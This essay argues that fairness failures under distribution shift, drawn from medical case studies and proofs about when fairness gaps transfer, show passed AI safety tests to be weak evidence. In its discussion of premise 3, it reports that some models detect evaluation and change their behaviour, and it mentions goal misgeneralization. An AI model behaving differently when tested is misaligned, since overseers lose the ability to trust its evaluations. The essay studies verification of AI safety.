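# What fairness failures under distribution shift show about verifying AI safety

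## The argument from fairness tests to safety tests

*Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) describes a model for recognising skin conditions that was trained on data from patients in the United States. The largest gap in accuracy between age groups was 1.05 percentage points on patients there, but 12.86 points on patients in Colombia. Failures like this matter to anyone who uses such models in a hospital or a bank. They may also matter for AI safety, because developers train and test a system for some safety property in one setting and then rely on that property in another.

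In machine learning, a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside a program, called a model, until its outputs fit a set of examples well. A classifier sorts cases into categories, such as "eczema" or "psoriasis". A language model learns from a large body of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write. An agent takes a series of actions toward some end, such as finishing a level of a game or repairing software. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a smaller set of examples, to change how it behaves. In reinforcement learning, the system acts and gets a score, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) models advanced AI as a system that combines most of these, in which developers first train a large model to predict data and then fine-tune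 it by reinforcement learning on rewards derived from human judgements.

### Shifts and gaps

The source distribution is the population of cases from which developers drew a model's training and test data. The deployment distribution is the population of cases the model is used on, and any difference between the two is a distribution shift. Developers commonly set aside part of the source data for testing, so an ordinary test score measures performance in distribution, on cases like those in training, but does not directly measure performance out of distribution. A property transfers if it holds on both the source and deployment distributions.

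Schrouff and colleagues sort shifts by asking which part of the data the new setting changes directly.

- A demographic shift changes who appears. People over 65 might make up 10% of patients at the source and 30% in deployment.
- A covariate shift changes the inputs. A clinic's own camera might take 90% of the photographs at the source and 20% in deployment, where patients use their phones.
- A label shift changes the outcomes, or the way people record them. Among patients of the same age and sex, 2% might have psoriasis in one country and 6% in another.

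The last case specifies "of the same age and sex" because an older population has more age-related disease even if the disease behaves identically in both places, and that is a demographic shift. Real settings often mix these kinds of shift. For example, a new imaging device can change both how images look and which patients are imaged. Terminology also varies. *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* (2024), a survey, uses "covariate shift" for any change in the overall distribution of inputs, and adds "dependence shift" for a change in how strongly a sensitive attribute, such as sex or race, is associated with the outcome.

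A fairness gap is the difference between groups in some chosen rate. If a model is right about 91% of younger patients and 84% of older ones, the accuracy gap is 7 points. Demographic parity is the condition that groups receive positive decisions at equal rates, so a lender that approves 30% of men must approve 30% of women. Equalized odds is the condition that groups have equal true positive and false positive rates: a screening tool might flag 80% of the sick and 10% of the healthy in every group. Write f(X) for the decision, Z for the group and Y for the truth, with 1 for a positive decision. The two conditions are then

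- demographic parity: P(f(X) = 1 | Z = 1) = P(f(X) = 1 | Z = 0)
- equalized odds: P(f(X) = 1 | Z = 1, Y = y) = P(f(X) = 1 | Z = 0, Y = y), for every value of y.

A fairness gap can open while accuracy barely changes. Suppose that 20% of each of two groups, A and B, is sick at the source, and that in every hundred people the screening tool just described flags 16 of the 20 sick and 8 of the 80 healthy. It flags 24% of each group, so it meets both demographic parity and equalized odds, and it is right 88% of the time. Now suppose the tool is moved to a place where 20% of group A but 40% of group B is sick. With the same error rates, it still flags 24% of A but now flags 38% of B. The demographic parity gap has grown from zero to 14 points, while accuracy has fallen only to 87% if the groups are the same size. Whether fairness failed to transfer depends on the measure chosen. Equalized odds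 still holds, so someone who mainly wants sick people to have equal chances of detection could reasonably say that nothing has gone wrong.

### The argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Developers measure fairness, and enforce it, on data from the source distribution.
2. Fairness established there often fails on the deployment distribution, even where accuracy holds.
3. Developers establish the safety of advanced AI systems in the same way, by training and testing in one setting and relying on the result in another.
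4. So a passed safety test is weak evidence about how a system will behave in deployment.

"Weak" can be defined fairly precisely by how often systems that will behave well in deployment pass the test, and how often systems that will behave badly pass it. If those rates were 95% and 60%, someone who began at even odds should be only about 61% confident after a pass. The argument depends on the second rate, which single case studies of fairness cannot supply, since researchers tend to write up a model because it passed in one place and failed in another. Such a study shows only that the rate is above zero. Comparisons across many models come closer to estimating it.

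Premise 1 is fairly safe for classifiers. According to *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts*, traditional fairness methods typically assume that source and deployment data come from the same distribution. Language models complicate this because there is no natural population of cases to sample, so evaluators have to write the prompts themselves. In *Position*, Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026) asked one small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for several kinds of text about Christian and Muslim men and women in four occupations. They compared the rate of stereotyped keywords with a 5% threshold of the sort an audit might use. The rate was above the threshold for every group when the model continued a story but for no group when it wrote a personnel memo, so an evaluator who used only memos would have passed the model. The study covers one model and a small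 grid of prompts, but it suggests that a fairness result for a language model can fail to carry over from one reasonable test to another, even before deployment.

The argument depends most on premise 3, since the other two are only about fairness. Premise 3 has decent support. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, judges alignment (roughly, whether a system behaves as people intend) largely by behavioural evaluation, which means examining a model's outputs on a set of test inputs. When Anthropic calls Claude Opus 5 its "most aligned model to date on our automated behavioral audit", the claim is about scores on that audit, much as a fairness result is a score on a test set.

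But Anthropic also monitors its models in internal use, and for Claude Mythos 5.1 this monitoring caught rare instances of unwanted behaviour. That is evidence from deployment, though only a limited and friendly one. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes tests that deliberately include a shift. The researchers tested each fix for an alignment failure on a second benchmark from a different domain or with fresh scenarios, then ran an open-ended audit in which an automated auditor invented new situations. This is more demanding than a test on held-out source data. However, the researchers required the second benchmark to probe the same underlying mechanism as the first, because a fix for one mechanism need not work on another. They treat lying under pressure and lying on instruction, for example, as separate problems. Passing these tests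 is therefore evidence that a fix for a known failure works in new scenarios, but not that the model is free of unknown failures.

Even if fairness tests and safety tests use similar methods, they may look for different kinds of failure. Ngo and colleagues distinguish two ways a system can fail out of distribution. In capability misgeneralization it becomes incompetent, while in goal misgeneralization it competently pursues an unintended goal. A skin-condition model that makes more mistakes on older Colombians seems to have lost capability on part of the population. Writers on alignment mostly worry about goal misgeneralization. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, emphasizes whether objectives carry over to new settings much more than whether capabilities do. If the two failures have different causes, even plentiful fairness results could provide little evidence about the safety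 case. This seems to be the most serious objection to premise 3.

Two other differences have opposite effects on how much a passed test shows. A skin classifier cannot act on the fact that someone is testing it, but some recent models can tell evaluation from deployment and change their behaviour to suit, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for an international expert report. Anthropic found that the internal representations of Claude Sonnet 5 largely distinguish tests from real use, though with only modest effects on behaviour so far. This ability, called evaluation awareness, would make a passed safety test weaker evidence than a passed fairness test. The second difference is that a medical classifier often learns from a few clinics, while a language model learns from an enormous range of text, so less of what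 it meets in use may be new to it. Training on several distributions sometimes helps on an unfamiliar one; Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) report in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that one of them had seen this in speech recognition.

Different kinds of evidence bear on different parts of the argument. Proofs about fairness under shift bear on premise 2, because they state when a gap must stay fixed and when it can grow. Medical case studies test that premise on actual patients, and hiring experiments with language models test it on realistic prompts. Experiments on agents that learn the wrong goal, or on whether safe behaviour reaches new tasks, look for failed transfer in safety properties directly, so they bear on the conclusion even for someone who rejects the comparison with fairness. Research on the limits of behavioural tests also bears on the conclusion. Studies of assurance,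 meaning the evidence and argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, bear on premise 3, because they show what developers could rely on besides a passed test.

### Earlier links between shift and safety

Nobody appears to have published this argument in full, though informal versions may exist on the forums and blogs where much AI safety discussion takes place. Its parts were developed separately.

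Amodei and colleagues listed distribution shift as one of five research problems about accidents, which they defined as harmful behaviour that a system's designers did not intend. Their running example is a cleaning robot that learned on factory floors that harsh chemicals work well, and then uses them in an office. It has also never seen a pet, and tries to wash one with soap. They describe the problem formally as training a model on a distribution p₀ and then running it on a different one, p*, where developers have few or no labelled cases. The model should often perform well on p*, and should detect when it is performing badly. The second requirement addresses silent failure, which worried them most. A speech recogniser trained on clean recordings, for example, does poorly on noisy ones and is often highly confident in its mistakes. Safety checks can fail in the same way, since a check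 that relies on a vision model to tell whether a route is clear will be unreliable on any input that the vision model handles badly.

They also wrote that most machine learning has an "extremely brittle implicit contract" in which good performance follows only if the training and test distributions are identical, which is hard to check and rarely true. This is close to the conclusion of the argument from fairness, but they reached it without relying on fairness, which they listed separately as a related problem, along with privacy and security.

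*FactSheets* (2018), which proposes standard declarations for suppliers of AI services, groups dataset shift and fairness under safety. It asks suppliers to report the demographic make-up of both training and test data. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) calls fairness and bias problems "fundamentally alignment problems", because in both cases a system optimises something other than what people want. If that is right, a fairness failure is already a small alignment failure, and premise 3 relies less on analogy than it first seems to. Small and large failures may still respond differently to shift, however.

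Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, compared three of the five problems with real incidents. Distribution shift was not one of the three, but one of their cases, IBM's Watson cancer adviser, looks a lot like it. Watson learned from medical guidelines and journal articles because privacy law kept its developers from accessing patient records, and the project closed before any physician trusted it enough to use it on patients. In discussing the fatal crashes of an Uber test vehicle and a Tesla, Raji and Dobbe put more weight on neglected oversight and drivers' over-reliance than on the technical fault. Their cases show that people could come to harm even if a safety property transferred perfectly.

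*Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to making the full argument. It matches particular causes of shift with particular safety problems by comparing their mathematical definitions. One of these causes is spurious correlation. If nearly all the waterbirds in the training photographs appear over water, a classifier can learn to recognise the water. The background is then a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the source data but not everywhere. This is also a case of underspecification, because a model that relies on the bird and a model that relies on the water fit the source data about equally well, and only a photograph of a waterbird on land separates them.

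Liu and colleagues connect this one cause to both fairness and alignment. For fairness, they replace the environment with a protected attribute such as race. The requirement that a score mean the same thing in every environment then becomes the requirement that it mean the same thing for every group, which is a standard fairness condition. For alignment, they treat "recognise the bird" as the intended objective and "recognise the water" as the one the model learned. The mismatch appears when the backgrounds change. Their purpose is to let researchers borrow methods across fields, and they draw no conclusion about how much evidence a passed safety test provides. Their link to fairness also substitutes groups for environments, whereas the failure in the skin-condition model involves both, because the gap between groups changes from one environment to another.

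More recent work approaches the conclusion in other ways. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, on the OECD's AI policy site, cites the finding of the 2026 International AI Safety Report that current evaluation techniques often fail to anticipate real-world performance. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) contends that benchmarks which average over people and contexts can hide harm to minorities behind a high mean score. In other words, alignment scores can conceal fairness gaps. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, uses fairness directly as evidence about alignment, but to show that its targets are contested. Methods that remove bias from a model's word representations delete the link between "receptionist" and "female" but keep the one between "queen" and "female", so somebody has to decide which associations count as harmful. Großmann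 infers that people must make similarly contested choices about what to align AI to. He also argues that training on finite feedback cannot guarantee good behaviour outside the conditions of training and evaluation, but he does not use the fairness evidence to support that claim.

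## Proofs about when a fairness result carries over

Several groups of researchers have proved conditions under which a fairness gap measured in one setting must stay the same in another, and limits on how much it can grow when those conditions don't hold. These proofs can show what a developer would have to know about deployment before relying on a test done in the source setting, and much of this applies to safety tests too. They cannot show how often fairness fails in deployment, which is the subject of premise 2.

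### Three conditions for transfer

Schrouff and colleagues collect three conditions from earlier work. S stands for the environment (source or deployment), A for the group a person belongs to, Y for the true outcome and V for the inputs the model uses. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and | means "given". The model stays fixed.

- The error rate on any given input stays the same if Y ⊥ S | V. In other words, people with identical inputs have the same chance of being sick in both places.
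- The demographic parity gap stays the same if V ⊥ S | A. Within each group, the mix of inputs is the same in both places.
- The equalized odds gap stays the same if V ⊥ S | Y, A. Among the sick members of each group the mix of inputs is the same in both places, and so it is among the healthy members.

Both fairness conditions rely on the fact that a fixed model turns the same mix of inputs into the same mix of decisions. If the mix of inputs within each group stays the same, so do the groups' approval rates and the difference between them. For equalized odds, the same reasoning applies separately to the sick and the healthy people in each group.

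The condition on error concerns how outcomes relate to inputs, while the fairness conditions concern how common different inputs are. A fairness gap can therefore open even when a model is as accurate as before on every kind of case, though its overall accuracy may change if hard cases become more or less common. All three conditions are sufficient but not necessary. A gap can also stay the same by chance, and a model that approves everyone has no gap under any distribution.

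If only the sizes of the groups change, both fairness conditions hold. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) gives the example of a model that approves 80% of one group and 40% of another. As the second group grows from none of the population to all of it, the overall approval rate falls linearly from 80% to 40%, but the gap between the groups stays at 40 points. This guarantee is unusually strong because the developer doesn't need to know what the group sizes will be, only that nothing changes within the groups.

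Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, relax that assumption a little. They let the outcome become more or less common within each group, while the sick and healthy members of each group look just as they did before. Equalized odds then carries over exactly. Demographic parity generally does not, because a group's approval rate is

approval rate = π × (true positive rate) + (1 − π) × (false positive rate),

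where π is the share of the group with a positive outcome. The screening tool in the previous section flagged 80% of the sick and 10% of the healthy, so each extra point of disease in a group raised the share it flagged by 0.7 points. A rise of 20 points in one group produced the 14-point gap. Asiaee and Aryan prove that a classifier can satisfy demographic parity both before and after such a change only if it is no better than chance or the changes in the two groups stand in one exact ratio. For a tool with the same error rates in both groups, the disease would have to rise or fall by the same amount in each.

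In their simulations, the equalized odds gap stayed at about 3 points while the demographic parity gap grew from near zero to more than 20. But they built these shifts to satisfy their own assumption, so the simulations confirm the algebra and provide little evidence of how often real shifts satisfy that assumption.

### A gap under an unchanged model

Equalized odds can also fail if the mix of cases changes among the sick people in one group. Suppose a model detects 60% of mild cases and 90% of severe ones, in men and women alike. At the source, half of each group's cases are mild, so the detection rate for both is 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 90% = 75%. In deployment, 80% of the women's cases are mild, perhaps because women there see a doctor earlier, while the men's mix is unchanged. The women's detection rate falls to 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 90% = 66%, 9 points below the men's. This shift violates the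 condition V ⊥ S | Y, A, because sick women's inputs are distributed differently in deployment than at the source.

The model treats every patient as it did before, and a man and a woman with equally severe cases still have equal chances of detection, so it is debatable whether the gap is unfair. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) calls a closely related problem infra-marginality. If the distribution of risk differs between groups, applying one threshold to everybody typically produces different error rates, so it is hard to tell from the error rates alone whether anyone is discriminating. Someone who takes this view could say that the hospital should compare patients of equal severity, and that fairness, properly measured, did transfer. Someone else could reply that the hospital chose a model that is weak on mild cases, and that it now misses sick women more often than sick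 men. On either view, if the developer promised equal detection rates for men and women, that promise no longer holds.

### Population statistics and per-input rules

A fairness gap of this kind depends on both the model and the population, whereas whether a model satisfies a rule such as "never do X on any input" depends only on the model. A model that satisfies such a rule therefore satisfies it in every hospital and every country.

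Research on program verification, which aims to prove how a program will behave, illustrates the difference. A verifier can prove that a program never divides by zero by examining the program and the inputs it allows. Proving group fairness also requires a description of the population, which *Fairness as a Program Property* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2016) supplies as a second program. In the paper's example, a hiring program accepts anyone from a top-five college, or anyone with enough experience to make up for a lower-ranked college. It does not use ethnicity. The population program places minority applicants' colleges five ranks lower on average. With the numbers chosen in the paper, the hiring program would accept about 19% of majority applicants and 9% of minority applicants. Removing the five-rank difference makes the two rates equal without any change to the hiring program.

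Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021), in *Impossibility results for fair representations*, prove that any classifier that does not give everyone the same answer violates demographic parity almost as badly as possible on some population. They construct this population by taking half from members of one group whom the classifier approves and half from members of the other group whom it rejects. They prove a similar result for equalized odds, which applies to any classifier that does not give everyone the same answer, unless it is always right or always wrong. The proofs show that no useful classifier can be guaranteed to satisfy demographic parity on every population. They do not show that large failures are likely, because the populations are contrived and no real clinic would have such patients.

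Fairness and safety results both fall on each side of this distinction. Individual fairness, which requires that similar people receive similar decisions, can be written as a rule about every pair of possible inputs, so whether it holds does not depend on which people the system is used on. Many safety results, however, are population statistics.

### Rates of unsafe behaviour

The arithmetic in the example of mild and severe cases also applies to a language model that behaves unsafely on, say, 0.01% of common inputs and 10% of rare ones. If 1% of the inputs in testing are rare, the overall rate of unsafe behavior is 0.99 × 0.01% + 0.01 × 10%, or about 0.11%. If 20% of the inputs in deployment are rare, the rate is 0.8 × 0.01% + 0.2 × 10%, or about 2.0%. The same model would behave unsafely about 18 times as often in deployment as in testing. The rate could have risen at most twentyfold,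 because no kind of input became more than 20 times as common.

Some developers' methods already allow for this. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) uses a sample of recent conversations to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. It presents the forecasts as estimates conditional on that sample, because new applications, new tools, world events and even the season can change what people ask. WildChat, a public collection of conversations, was informative but a substantially weaker guide. A simulation of one million conversations would also probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million.

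A per-input rule would avoid the dependence on traffic, but for language models it is hard to state and even harder to establish. These models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a harmless answer many times and then a harmful one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) therefore separates the distribution of inputs from the distribution of outputs for each input. The closest a rule can then come to requiring that a model never produce harmful output is to require that the probability of harm stay below some limit on every input. The paper also found that this probability can be sensitive to small changes in a prompt, so a good result on one prompt is limited evidence even about very similar prompts.

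The comparison with fairness is imperfect. A fairness gap can stay the same under a shift that makes a failure rate much worse, because equal changes in the two groups cancel out in the gap but not in the failure rate. If the men's cases had also become 80% mild, both groups would have had a detection rate of 66% and the gap would have stayed at zero, while the share of missed cases would have risen from 25% to 34%.

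However, a failure rate of exactly zero at the source stays zero in any population whose inputs all occur at the source, whatever their proportions, because there are no failures to become more common. A fairness gap of zero is not guaranteed to carry over, because the errors in the two groups may only balance at the source, as they did when both groups were at 75%. The zero failure rate would be a real advantage for safety if developers could establish it, but with a finite test they can usually show only that the rate is low.

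### Bounds for shifts of limited size

A fairness gap may change when the distribution shifts, so a developer might want to know how large it could become. In *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022) assume that the shift within each group g is no larger than some limit B_g, and derive the largest gap that any shift within those limits could produce.

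When the outcome becomes more or less common but the sick and the healthy look as before, B_g limits the change in each group's prevalence. For two groups, their bound on the demographic parity gap is

new gap ≤ old gap + Σ B_g × |true positive rate − false positive rate|,

where the sum runs over the groups and each group has its own rates. For the screening tool, with a limit of zero for one group and 20 points for the other, this gives 0.2 × 0.7, or 14 points, which is exactly the gap that appeared. With a limit of 20 points for both groups it gives 28 points. The gap would reach 28 only if the disease spread in one group and receded in the other. If it rose equally in both, there would be no gap at all. Chen and colleagues point out this weakness: the bound contains the size of each group's change but not its direction. They also point out that the bound grows as the classifier gets better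 at separating sick from healthy, so accuracy and guaranteed transfer of demographic parity conflict.

A second bound covers covariate shift, which they define as a change in the mix of inputs that leaves the chance of each outcome, given the inputs and the group, as it was. It is

new gap ≤ old gap + Σ √( β_g (1 − β_g) × Var(ω_g) ).

Here β_g is the group's approval rate at the source, and ω_g is how many times as common each input is in deployment as at the source. The variance of ω_g measures the size of the shift. The bound also works for the mild and severe cases if we count only sick patients and replace "approved" with "detected". Among women, mild cases became 1.6 times as common and severe ones 0.4 times as common, which gives a variance of 0.36. With β = 0.75, the bound is about 26 points, nearly three times the actual gap of 9 points. The bound is this loose because it uses only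 the overall detection rate and the size of the shift, and ignores which cases the model misses. With half of the cases mild at the source, no model with a 75% detection rate there could produce a gap of more than 15 points under this shift.

Chen and colleagues compared their bounds with real shifts in US census data, for classifiers that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, with men and women as the groups. For models built on 2014 data and applied to the same state in 2018, the bound on demographic parity was higher than the actual change but of the same order of magnitude. For models moved from one state to another, it was useful only for some choices of the classifiers' thresholds. This is decent evidence that the bounds can be informative, at least for this kind of data. But the researchers had data from both ends of each shift and used it to check which assumption roughly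 held. A developer who has only source data cannot make that check or measure B_g, because nothing in the source data limits how different the next population will be. Unless she can justify some limit on other grounds, she has no bound and cannot rule out the contrived populations of Lechner and colleagues.

She also needs to know what kind of shift to expect. She cannot simply add the two bounds when prevalence and inputs change together, as they did in the skin-condition study. *From Fragile to Certified* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2025) offers a newer certificate that covers every population within a chosen distance of the test data. The distance is roughly how far people's features would have to move to turn one population into the other, and somebody still has to choose it. The certificate could cover the change in severity among women if the chosen distance were large enough, but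 it would not cover the spread of a disease in one group, because it holds the shares of groups and outcomes fixed.

Schrouff and colleagues designed statistical tests that compare a small sample from deployment with the source data to find which parts have changed. They caution that the tests can point to a problem but should not be used to conclude that a feature is invariant, since a small sample may miss a change.

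### Fairness at every value of a factor

*Transferring Fairness under Distribution Shifts via Fair Consistency Regularization* (An, Che and colleagues, 2022) takes a different approach that needs no limit on the size of the shift. It assumes that a fixed process generates the data from a set of underlying factors, such as a patient's age or the equipment that took an image. In a subpopulation shift, the same values of each factor occur in the source and deployment data, but in different proportions. In a domain shift, the deployment data contains values that never occurred in the source data, such as a new scanner.

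For subpopulation shifts, they prove that if a model satisfies equalized odds separately at every value of the factor that changes, it also satisfies equalized odds in deployment. The overall gap is a weighted average of the gaps at each value, so if those gaps are all zero, the overall gap is zero whatever the weights. The developer needs to know which factor will change and to have tested the model at each of its values, but she doesn't need to know the new proportions.

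The proof also assumes that both groups have the same mix of factor values. The model that detected 60% of mild and 90% of severe cases was perfectly fair at every level of severity, but a gap still opened because the mix changed for women only. Testing at every value therefore protects against changes that affect both groups alike, but real changes will often affect them differently.

The guarantee no longer holds under a domain shift, because a model that is fair at the values a developer has tested may be unfair at one she hasn't. An and colleagues illustrate this with computer-generated pictures of objects. A model they trained to be fair on mostly small objects stayed accurate and fair on mostly large ones. But when the training pictures contained no large objects, both accuracy and fairness collapsed.

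They found much the same with models that classify gender from photographs of faces, with race as the group. Training for fairness on one collection of photographs roughly halved the equalized odds gap on that collection, from 4.8 points to 2.4. It made almost no difference on a second collection from other sources, where the gap was 9.8 points with the fairness training and 9.9 without it. The accuracy of the model trained for fairness also fell, from 93% on the first collection to 74% on the second.

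Their remedy reduced the gap on the second collection to 5.7 points and raised accuracy to 86%. It uses unlabelled photographs from the second collection and trains the model to give the same answer when a photograph is altered, for instance rotated or brightened, with equal weight on each group. The alterations have to resemble the differences between the old and new photographs. When the researchers used only cropping and flipping, the gap stayed small but accuracy reached only 77%. So even this method requires a sample from deployment and a fairly good idea of how it differs from the original data.

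## Medical models tested on patients from elsewhere

Researchers have used hospital data to test premise 2 in two ways. Some test one model on its original patients and then on patients elsewhere, so they can examine closely what changed. Others train many models and check whether those that look fair in one hospital also look fair in another.

### A skin model in three countries

Schrouff and colleagues trained a skin-condition model on 12,024 adult cases that a teledermatology service collected at 17 sites in two US states. Each case included one to six photographs and the patient's age and sex. The model chose among 26 common conditions and an "other" category, and the researchers counted an answer as right if the correct category was among its top three. They tested it on 1,924 other US cases, 1,843 cases from Colombia and 21,661 from skin cancer clinics in Australia and New Zealand.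 The table gives the percentage of right answers, averaged over ten copies of the model that differed only in their random starting points.

| Age | United States | Colombia | Australia and New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 88.5 | 81.9 | 87.5 |
| 30–44 | 88.4 | 80.2 | 77.6 |
| 45–64 | 88.9 | 74.7 | 68.4 |
| 65–89 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 66.2 |
| All patients | 88.5 | 79.4 | 70.9 |

The model scored 7 points lower in Colombia than in the US for the youngest adults and 19 points lower for the oldest, so the age gap grew from about 1 point to 13. In Australia and New Zealand the gap was about 21 points. The US test included only 194 patients aged 65 or over, so the true US gap could plausibly have been 5 points, but that is still far too small to explain the gaps abroad.

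The case supports premise 2 less strongly than it first seems to, because overall accuracy fell too, by 9 points in Colombia, and anyone who checked it would have seen the drop. Other gaps hardly changed. The gap between men and women was about 1 point in both countries, and the largest gap between groups of skin types went from 6 points to 5.5, although few patients in either country had the darkest skin. The model had trained only on adults, yet in Colombia it did best on 544 children, at 85%, so it did not simply do worse on the patients least like those it trained on.

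To find out what had changed, the researchers first drew a diagram of cause and effect. They assumed that age and sex affect which condition a patient has, and that all three affect the photographs. They then tested whether the country made a further difference at each step.

- For age and sex, they compared the two sets of patients directly. The median age was 40 in the US data and 44 in the Colombian data, while the proportions of men and women were similar.
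- For the conditions, they first had to remove the effect of age and sex. They trained a classifier to guess the country from a patient's age and sex, and used its guesses to weight the cases so that the two countries had the same mix. After weighting, three of the 27 categories still differed significantly in how common they were.
- For the photographs, they also matched the conditions. A photograph contains too many numbers to compare one by one, so they compared the outputs of a model that had learned to recognise conditions from photographs. These differed too. Among women over 65 with a common benign growth, for example, the median case had three photographs in the US and five in Colombia.

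When run on two random halves of the same data, the tests had a false alarm rate close to the intended 5%.

All three parts of the data had therefore shifted at once, and none of the proven conditions for transfer held. The tests don't show which shift caused the age gap. They also would not have predicted it, since the gap between men and women stayed small under the same shifts. Changes in how common each condition was can't fully explain the age gap, because the pattern across ages also changed within single conditions. For example, the model recognised the benign growth about equally well at every age in the US, but better in older patients in Colombia.

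Training on more varied patients, an obvious remedy, did not close the age gap. The researchers added the Australian cases to the US ones, which roughly doubled the training data, and tested the new model in Colombia. Overall accuracy there moved closer to accuracy at the source, but the age gap in the accuracy of the model's top answer was 11.4 points, compared with 11.5 before.

Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, tried the same remedy more systematically with intensive-care records from 12 US hospitals. They trained a model on 1,000 patients from one hospital, added 1,000 from another, and measured the change in accuracy for each ethnic group at the first hospital. At one hospital, adding data from any of the others raised accuracy overall and for White and Black patients, but almost always lowered it for patients recorded as "Other".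 They also looked for a way to choose helpful data in advance, but neither the number of patients from a group nor the similarity of the two hospitals' patients predicted whether that group would benefit.

Artificial data have had mixed results too. *FairGen* (2026) describes a system that generates medical images to make training data more balanced. On three outside image collections, its accuracy stayed competitive, but it did better on some fairness measures and worse on others.

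### A correction that backfired in another ward

Schrouff and colleagues' second case is a better example of fairness failing while accuracy holds. They trained a model to predict, from the first 24 hours of an intensive-care stay, whether it would last more than three days. All the records came from one Boston hospital. They used its medical, surgical and trauma units (17,641 patients) as the source population and two heart units (10,442 patients) to represent deployment.

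The model's accuracy was 78.6% at the source and 79.7% in the heart units. The largest gap between age groups was about 7 points in both, so its size alone doesn't show that the model's fairness changed. At the source, the model was about as accurate on patients aged 45 to 64 as on patients overall, but in the heart units it was 3 to 4 points more accurate on that age group than on patients overall.

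The researchers then corrected the model for equalized odds across age groups by adjusting its predictions after training. At the source, this reduced the violation of equalized odds to nearly zero and the accuracy gap from 7 points to 0.8. In the heart units, the same correction raised the violation from 0.05 to 0.16 and the accuracy gap to 11.4 points. A separate correction for demographic parity also removed the gap at the source but made no clear difference in the heart units.

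A correction of this kind can backfire because it offsets errors the model makes at the source. Suppose a model detects 80% of long stays among younger patients but 70% among older ones, and the correction lowers the threshold for older patients until the rates are equal. In another ward, the uncorrected rates might be 80% and 78%. The same lower threshold might then raise the older patients' rate to 87%, turning a gap of 2 points into one of 7.

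The statistical tests again found several shifts at once. The heart patients were older and more often male, and they differed in medical history and treatment even after matching. The researchers suspect the main cause was the reason for admission, which was not one of the model's inputs. They found no direct effect of the unit on laboratory results or length of stay, but the tests could easily have missed one because there were so many variables to match.

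The correction made the source test less informative, which is the most striking part of this case for verification. Before the correction, a 7-point gap at the source accurately predicted the gap in the heart units. Afterwards, the gap was 0.8 points at the source but 11.4 points in the heart units. A developer who adjusts any system until it passes a test may face the same problem if the adjustment depends on features of the test setting. However, this evidence comes from one correction on one split of one hospital's patients, in conditions where the researchers' theory had led them to expect no benefit.

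### Thousands of chest X-ray models

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital. Each model learned to recognise an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung, or an X-ray with nothing wrong. The researchers grouped patients by age, race, sex, or sex together with race. They trained one model for each combination of the four tasks, four groupings, six training methods, 12 settings per method and three random starts. They then tested the models on five other collections of X-rays from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam.

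They measured fairness as the difference between groups in how often a model missed illness. They measured accuracy with the AUROC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

In Boston, models trained in the standard way to recognise an enlarged heart had a gap of 20 points between the youngest and oldest adults. Several fairness methods nearly closed it with little loss of AUROC.

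Accuracy also carried over well. For every combination of task and grouping, models with a higher AUROC in Boston tended to have a higher one elsewhere. Fairness carried over much less consistently. For fluid around the lungs, with patients grouped by age, the correlation between a model's gap in Boston and its gap elsewhere was 0.98. For a collapsed lung, with patients grouped by sex and race, it was −0.50, so models that looked fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Of the 16 combinations, five had a negative correlation and three had a positive one below 0.5. For the other eight, the Boston test was at least a moderately good guide to which models would be fairer elsewhere.

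A correlation only concerns the order of the models, though, so it could be 0.98 even if every gap doubled in the new hospitals. To learn how often unfair models pass, someone would have to set a limit on the gap, such as 5 points, and count the models that met it in Boston but exceeded it elsewhere. A similar comparison for safety tests would require many models and a reliable record of how each behaved in use. Archives of labelled X-rays make such a record easy to obtain, but unsafe behaviour by a language model may be rare or go unnoticed.

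Yang and colleagues also split the change in a gap into its parts:

new gap = old gap + (change in group 1's error rate) − (change in group 2's error rate).

One of their models was trained on Californian X-rays to recognise images with nothing wrong. In California, the rate at which it wrongly called ill patients healthy differed by only −0.1 points between women and men. In Boston the gap was 3.2 points, because the error rate rose by 3.9 points for women but only 0.8 for men. The equation is true by definition, so it can't be used to forecast a gap without labelled data from the new hospital.

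Some of the contrast between accuracy and fairness may arise because fairness is measured less precisely. The AUROC uses every patient, while a gap in missed diagnoses depends on the sick patients in the smaller group. The Boston evaluation included about 5,000 X-rays of Black women. If 3.4% of them showed a collapsed lung, as in the whole collection, that is about 170 X-rays, and a miss rate of 30% would have a standard error of around 3.5 points. Noise of that size weakens correlations. A developer's own fairness test would be just as noisy, so it would still be weak evidence. But if noise is the problem, the remedy would be to test more patients, not necessarily patients from the new hospital.

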